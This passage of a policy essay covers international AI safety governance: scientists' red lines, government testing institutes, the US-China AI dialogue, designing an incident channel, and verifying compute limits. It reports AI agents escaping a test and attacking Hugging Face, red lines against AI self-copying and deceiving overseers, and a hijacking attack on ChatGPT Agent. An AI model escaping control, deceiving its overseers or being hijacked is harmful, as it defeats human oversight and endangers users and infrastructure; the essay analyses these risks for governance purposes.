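| Deceiving its designers or regulators about these abilities | Evading human oversight through "manipulation and deception" |

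The red lines from the Beijing meeting and the Seoul statement both contain the words "without explicit human approval". This is the closest match between any of the dialogues and an official document. It may be a coincidence, since researchers had tested GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself a year before the Beijing meeting, and the British officials who helped prepare the Seoul summit knew that work well. The ministers did not credit the dialogue. China, whose scientists had helped write the red lines, did not sign the Seoul statement.

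Other proposals had no visible effect. At Ditchley, the scientists asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, but neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the companies' Seoul commitments set a minimum share. In the Venice statement, the scientists called for international preparations for AI emergencies. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 serves a similar purpose, but neither government mentioned the scientists, and the Hugging Face attack was a more obvious reason for both to create it. In the Shanghai statement, the scientists asked for red lines that countries could verify, but governments have not agreed on any.

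The dialogues have had a more visible effect through the people who attend them. Russell, Yao and Zhang are all senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Scientists who already know one another can tell more easily whether a disagreement over a draft is about evidence or about politics. This benefit is hard to measure, but the dialogues cost little, and official talks between the two governments lapsed for much of the period.

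### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, the Singaporean government invited more than 100 researchers from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety research should study first. The group included people from American and Chinese universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in May.

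The researchers divided the work into three areas:

- **Assessment:** measuring how dangerous a system is and how likely it is to cause harm.
- **Development:** building systems that do what their designers intend.
- **Control:** monitoring systems after release and stopping them when something goes wrong.

Scientists looked for subjects on which rivals gain by cooperating. A better way to stop a runaway AI agent, for example, helps every country and reveals little about how to build a stronger model. Rival aircraft makers share safety information for much the same reason.

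Singapore's choice of subject made agreement easier because a list of research questions restricts nobody. The summit texts show no direct sign of the Consensus. Its natural users are research funders, who could carry out much of it without a new international agreement.

### Testing models for governments

Scientists in an AI institute can sometimes test a model before its release, something outside researchers can rarely do. Britain and the United States set up the first institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. An international network of institutes, which does not include China, was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

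The network has run three joint exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on a Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, members tested models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. In the third, in July 2025, they tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or could help with fraud and cyberattacks.

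An agreement on dangerous capabilities would depend on scientists' technical work on how to test models. If two countries test the same model and get different scores, they can't agree on whether it has passed a threshold.

The institutes' names have changed with their governments' priorities. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In March, the American standards body NIST, which housed the US institute, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. The US institute became CAISI in June and was also given the task of resisting foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and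 Science. Britain coordinates it, and the United States remains a member. In October 2026, CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Testing continued under all these names. Access is a bigger worry than wording, as the autumn of 2026 showed.

### When Washington blocked British tests

In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to stop giving Britain's institute their models before release. It argued that American officials should test the models first because the companies are American, according to Коммерсантъ's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic then stopped British officials from examining its new Claude Mythos 5.1.

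LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the administration reversed its decision about two weeks later, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) calls the reversal a softer stance towards international safety work. The account comes from the *Telegraph*, and spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

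The request was not legally binding, but Anthropic complied. British scientists therefore depend on the goodwill of the companies and the White House. Few other members of the network could replace them. Singapore's institute receives about S$10 million a year, Australia's has A$29.9 million for four years, and Japan's has about 23 employees. If British law required models to be tested before they could be sold in Britain, the British institute would depend less on goodwill, though companies might then release their best models there later.

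### A test that changed a product

In at least one well-documented case, an institute's results led to a change. In 2025, CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

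OpenAI could act quickly because the testers had shown it a specific fault with a known repair. A finding that a model might help someone make a biological weapon is harder to act on, because there may be no quick fix and the company would have to delay or restrict a product. In this case, the testers also influenced a company without any government having to make a decision.

The US government has delayed releases too, but the role of test results is less clear. In summer 2026, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at first so that officials could assess it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The restriction came before the assessment, so the results can't have caused it. They may have helped end it, but the government has not said what it found.

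### Hinton's briefing to Congress

Some scientists advise legislators directly. On 16 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a private briefing for members of Congress. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Stan (2026) in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

When reporters asked Hinton afterwards how long Congress had to create safeguards, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl" and said AI was now designing better AI, so "we need to slow down". Hinton spoke only for himself, and the scientific panels would not have made that recommendation.

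Sanders had invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat, and Senator John Kennedy was the only Republican. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming an independent and superior species would deserve serious attention, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution. He had asked the Senate to pass his own "kill switch" bill quickly, but Senator Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it by refusing unanimous consent, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026).

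The debate began before the briefing, though the briefing may have added to the urgency. Two House members had proposed a separate kill-switch bill in July, and Senate leaders had reopened talks on catastrophic risks because of the Hugging Face attack. Almost a third of Hinton's year will have passed by the time the new Congress meets in January.

A private briefing lets politicians ask basic questions without embarrassment. But Fourlis (2026) notes in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that the briefing to Congress was not a formal hearing, so there is no transcript or sworn testimony. Other scientists can't check what the speakers said, and voters can't see how their representatives responded.

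Hinton's deadline also deserves caution, because he gave no calculation for it and his forecasts have been wrong before. In 2016, he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are still in demand. His expertise in neural networks makes his account of how the systems work valuable, but that expertise is not enough to predict when Congress will run out of time.

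### Disagreement, industry ties and government appointments

Politicians who dislike the scientists' advice can point out that scientists disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has called fears of an existential threat from AI "complete B.S." But the dispute is mainly about what future systems will do. Scientists disagree much less about things they can test, such as whether a current model can find a software flaw.

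The Safety Report's writing group also includes people with very different expectations about AI. Tom Davidson studies how AI could speed up its own development, while Sayash Kapoor co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society more gradually. If both accept a finding, a minister has little reason to treat it as the opinion of one camp. Legislators lose this advantage when they invite speakers from only one side, as Sanders largely did.

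Ties to industry are harder to avoid because companies employ many of the leading experts and control access to the models. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 Safety Report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Reviewers can correct technical errors, but they can also press for gentler wording. The writers made the final decisions. But readers could better judge the companies' influence if the team published the comments and its replies, as the IPCC does. Scientists outside industry also have interests. Bengio, for instance, leads LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI and could benefit if governments funded more of that work.

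Governments also choose many of the people who advise them. They nominate reviewers for the Safety Report, appoint the UN panel and employ the scientists in the institutes. An authoritarian state is unlikely to nominate a critic of its own AI policy. The risk of government interference is smallest for the Safety Report, where the nominees can't overrule the writers, and greatest in the institutes, where a government can change the mission, reassign the staff or keep the results secret. Having several countries' institutes test the same model would offer some protection, because no single government could suppress the findings. For American models, this works only as long as the US government allows the other countries' institutes access.

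## Whether rival governments can reach agreements and check them

Britain regained access to American models within weeks because it is an ally and one minister could lobby for it. The United States and China do not have that kind of trust. An agreement on the most capable models would need both of them, because together they hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Since 2024, they have agreed to talk about AI, to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and to warn each other of AI incidents, but none of these agreements gives either side a way to check on the other.

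### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. VOV World's *China US reach five point consensus following Wang Blinken meeting* reports that their foreign ministers confirmed the first round as part of a wider consensus. The delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the results modest.

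In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing, but they did not define "control" or provide for any checks. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither wanted a computer to start a nuclear war. Little further cooperation followed, according to Malay Mail (2026).

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed on an official AI dialogue, which Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at first confirmed only informally. Expectations for the first meeting were low. The consultant Paul Triolo thought it might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's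 *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired that meeting in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington and 28 months after Geneva. If the time horizon of AI agents doubled every four to seven months, it would have grown between 16 and 128 times in that period.

China and the United States held the dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It therefore had two chairs with real authority, which the Geneva talks had lacked. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the talks on AI, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Finance and trade officials also don't test frontier models, so they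 would have to bring people who do.

### The September texts compared

Each government published its own version of what the leaders agreed in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both versions, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's full list.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
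|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Preferred term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two versions are close enough to show that officials negotiated the wording together. The main difference is the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the name, said it respected the American wording, which is not the same as adopting it. The difference does no harm while both sides are talking about AI in general. But if a later agreement imposed duties, a government could claim that "super intelligence" meant only AI far beyond human ability, and that the duties therefore applied to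 nothing it had built.

The Chinese text also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments plan to speed up this work. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

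### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

China published a statement on the leaders' 19 November meeting in Shenzhen, but the White House had not yet done so when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported on the meeting. The American account comes mostly from what Trump and Bessent told journalists.

| Point | American accounts | Chinese account |
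|---|---|---|
| AI safety in general | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control |
| Military use | Not autonomous for major military actions | Not mentioned |
| Next step | Guardrails, with no date or details | An action plan for relations as a whole |

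Both sides say that people should remain in control of AI, but only Bessent says that Xi agreed to apply this to military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that the military agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. China may well accept the agreement, since it fits what Xi said about human control. But China has not formally endorsed it, so Bessent's account is weaker evidence of a commitment than the Lima statement was.

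Bessent also described the agreement in three different ways in one television interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

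The first version would cover a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but the second probably would not. The third would allow a commander to order an attack and then let drones choose their own targets. Each military could follow the version that suited it.

The United States is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear limits. An officer who approves each recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

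### The November exchange and the plans for Miami

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Three days earlier, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the dialogue move on to what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round took place.

Describing the American agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 argued that the two sides should first agree on risk categories, because governments that disagree on what counts as a major risk can't coordinate their response to one.

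There is no sign yet that the incident channel works. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were still setting it up, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting produced no announcement that the channel had opened.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the trade truce await a decision there. The G20 itself is unlikely to regulate AI, since *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States, as host, has asked the group not to. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’: sources* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said Washington had thinned out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders. Any progress on AI would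 therefore have to come from their private meeting. The most useful result would be a short text that defines an incident and names an office on each side.

### How an incident channel would work

If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might take it for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no attack was under way.

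The September texts don't say who would call whom or about what. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the triggers and the content of the warnings are also unclear. A workable procedure might look like this:

1. The company discovers the escape and tells its own government.
2. A duty office there checks the report against an agreed list of triggers, such as unauthorised access to another country's infrastructure.
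3. It sends the other country's duty office the time of the escape, the systems affected, ways to recognise the agents' activity, and whether the company has stopped them.
4. The other side confirms receipt, protects its systems and asks questions.
5. Both sides exchange a fuller account after the investigation.

The hardest part to agree on is which incidents should trigger an alert. Before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, Stan reports. Bessent later spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. Under either definition, there might be no duty to report an attack by criminals using a downloaded Chinese model. The list of triggers would need to be short enough to keep important warnings from being buried but long enough to include early signs of trouble.

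Governments also have to decide who responds to warnings. In the United States, Bessent leads the talks, but the experts are at the AI institute. In China, a warning might have to reach the right ministry first. Australia's experience with the OpenAI email shows what can happen when a warning goes to the wrong inbox.

A warning can also reveal too much. Technical details that would help the other country block the agents might also expose a software flaw that its spies could use. And a government could lie, blaming an escaped agent for an attack it had ordered. The channel would be more credible if the sender had to provide records that the other side could compare with its own, and if both sides had already exchanged honest warnings about smaller incidents.

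Governments also cannot use the channel to report incidents they do not know about. OpenAI took 11 days to conclude that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and up to 55 days to notice the Medicare breach. Domestic laws that make companies monitor their agents and report incidents quickly are therefore as important to the channel as a good connection to Beijing.

### The nuclear hotline and its limits

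The usual comparison is with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The first hotline carried written messages over a pair of teleprinter links, which left time for translation and for leaders to think. The two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain their fleets' movements.

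A 1971 agreement added some of the detail that the AI channel lacks. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar list for AI could start with agents that enter military or power networks.

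A hotline is useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a telephone link between the two militaries had existed for years. China has often suspended military contacts to show displeasure. A weekly exchange of routine messages between duty officers would be harder to cut off than a line reserved for ministers.

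AI incidents are also harder to detect and trace than missile launches, which only a handful of people can order and satellites can detect. Dozens of companies run AI agents, an agent can copy ordinary hackers' methods, and it may take weeks to find out who was responsible. The 1963 hotline connected two leaders who already knew there was a crisis, whereas governments would often have to use an AI channel to alert each other to one.

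### What rivals can safely work on together

For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Jeffrey Ding and his colleagues compared more than 40 policy documents from the two countries' governments and companies, in the original languages, and noted which risks and governance methods each covered. They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, support for involving many groups in governance, and interest in using AI to improve safety.

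These are sensible subjects for opening a dialogue because both sides already agree that they matter. But the same word can describe very different practices. In China, for example, transparency includes registering algorithms with the internet regulator, which also censors political content. The study also cannot reflect most of the Trump administration's policies, because it appeared in May 2025.

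Sharing research can be risky even on subjects where rival governments agree. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, examines whether cooperation on each kind of safety research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that two areas may be suitable, research on verification and shared protocols, meaning common procedures for developing and handling AI safely.

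The risk in Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices depends on what the countries share. Sharing how many times to repeat a test, or how to tell when a model has recognised that it is being tested, can help both countries without revealing much about either's models. Sharing the questions in a test for biological weapons is more dangerous because they show which steps in making a weapon are difficult. A rival could use the results to work out which of a company's models is worth stealing.

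If the United States alone developed a device to verify an AI agreement, China would suspect that it was also a spying tool. Engineers from both countries could instead design the device together and publish the design, so that each side could build and inspect its own copy.

Unofficial talks can help prepare agreements. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, wants the two countries to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear systems, and suggests that think tanks and retired officers keep discussing them between official rounds of talks.

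### What inspectors would have to check

A stronger agreement might limit how companies train or use frontier models. What inspectors would need to see depends on the promise.

| Promise | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a certain size | Electricity use, chip counts, computer records | Smaller or scattered runs |
| Safety tests before release | Outside testers repeat the tests | Access to commercial secrets |
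| No use of AI research agents beyond a limit | Records inside the company, embedded evaluators | Rivals would need to trust those evaluators |
| Humans involved in major military actions | Orders, exercises, command records | Secrecy, and software that can change in minutes |

Large training runs are the easiest to detect because they need so much electricity. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in training. Over 90 days, one chip would complete about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A run at the threshold in California's law, 10^26 operations, would therefore need:

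- 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) = about 32,000 chips
- 32,000 × 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling = about 45 megawatts

Satellites can photograph a data centre that uses more electricity than 30,000 American homes, along with its cooling equipment and power lines. But the images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether AI developers are following rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the training. Inspectors would compare some of the records with the log and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched. This would make a large run hard to hide, and inspectors would not have to take the whole model away. The method still needs work on chips and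 software, and a country would have to be willing to let inspectors in.

Small runs are much harder to find. By the same calculation, a run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would need about 1,100 chips and 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply. An agreement based only on the size of training runs would therefore go out of date, as the EU's threshold did.

The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions may be impossible to verify. An inspector could watch an exercise in which an officer approves every strike, but the military could change the software the next day. The agreement could still hold as long as each government fears losing control of its own weapons. That motive weakens in a war, when the side that waits for human approval may lose to a faster opponent.

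Satellite images and trade records are already available for checking an agreement, and METR's team at Anthropic shows that outsiders can work inside a company. Logging inside chips is still mostly a proposal. In the Cold War, Washington and Moscow first limited their missiles in 1972. Neither would admit inspectors, so they relied on satellites, and they agreed on detailed inspections only 15 years later. The United States and China could likewise begin with the few things they can already see. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reports.

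### Are chip controls leverage or an obstacle?

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Earlier controls had not stopped Chinese companies from renting such chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new restrictions, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

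Supporters of the controls can argue that they make talks easier. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks on AI. The controls also give Washington something to trade. It could offer China better chips in return for inspections, and those chips could contain the logging inspectors need.

So far, the administration has not offered such a trade. Bessent treats the competition and the military agreement as separate matters. He says Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence and that Chinese companies have ordered few. Access to that chip would therefore be a weak inducement. Better chips would be a stronger one, but on 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His cabinet is also divided, as Commerce Secretary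 Howard Lutnick is more willing to sell than Bessent.

In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan interprets American policy as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping America's technological advantage. Bessent himself describes the policy in much the same way. To Beijing, a promise to slow down or admit inspectors would then look like a way to make the American lead permanent.

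The controls may also make verification harder over time. Nearly all the best AI chips come from a few known manufacturers, whose sales records help show how many a country has. As Chinese companies switch to domestic chips, foreign governments will lose that information. Trump conceded at the same press conference that if the United States won't sell chips, China will make them itself. The controls still give the United States time, though. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind.

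China can retaliate, which limits how hard Washington can press. Participants in an unofficial US-China economic dialogue in October 2025 agreed that both countries' restrictions had hurt both economies, according to conclusions published by the National Committee on US-China Relations. The American side acknowledged that Chinese controls on rare earth metals affect the American chip and defence industries.

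The events of November suggest that the controls don't stop modest cooperation. Xi received Trump three days after the new rules. On the day they met, China's commerce ministry said that it firmly opposed recent American restrictions but that the two trade teams were in contact at all levels, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. Warning each other of accidents is worth doing whatever happens to chip sales, but China would probably ask for chips in return for limits on training.

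### Who oversees agreements between leaders?

Americans learned of the military agreement from a television interview, and the White House had not answered Frudd's request for more information by the time of publication. Congress has not voted on the agreement or on the incident channel. The law doesn't require a vote, because neither is a treaty and a president can exchange warnings with a foreign government on his own authority.

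Since 2023, American law has required the government to send Congress the text of significant non-binding arrangements with other countries. But the law exempts many arrangements made under the Defense Department's authority, and a spoken understanding has no text to send. The Democrats who take over the committees in January could ask Bessent to state under oath which of his three versions Xi accepted.

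Some secrecy is justified, because if every warning became public, companies and governments would send fewer, and criminals would learn about flaws before anyone had repaired them. The list of events that trigger a message, the offices in charge and the number of messages sent each year are much less sensitive. A congressional committee could see the messages themselves in closed session.

Informal agreements are also easy to abandon. The Geneva talks did not continue after a change of president, and Trump's successor could drop the dialogue without giving a reason. A treaty would last longer, but 67 senators would have to support it. Congress could more quickly pass the American half of the bargain as an ordinary law. It did something similar a month after the Lima meeting, when it added to the annual defence law a policy that AI must not weaken human control over nuclear weapons.

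Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills in June that would protect human accountability, judgment and skills as the American military adopts AI. Congress has not passed them. They would apply regardless of what China did, so opponents could fairly object that they would bind only one side. But a public law would give Beijing better evidence of American intentions than an interview on CNBC, because Congress and the press can check whether the Pentagon follows it. The United States has no such evidence about China, where no independent legislature or press could expose the army for breaking Xi's word.
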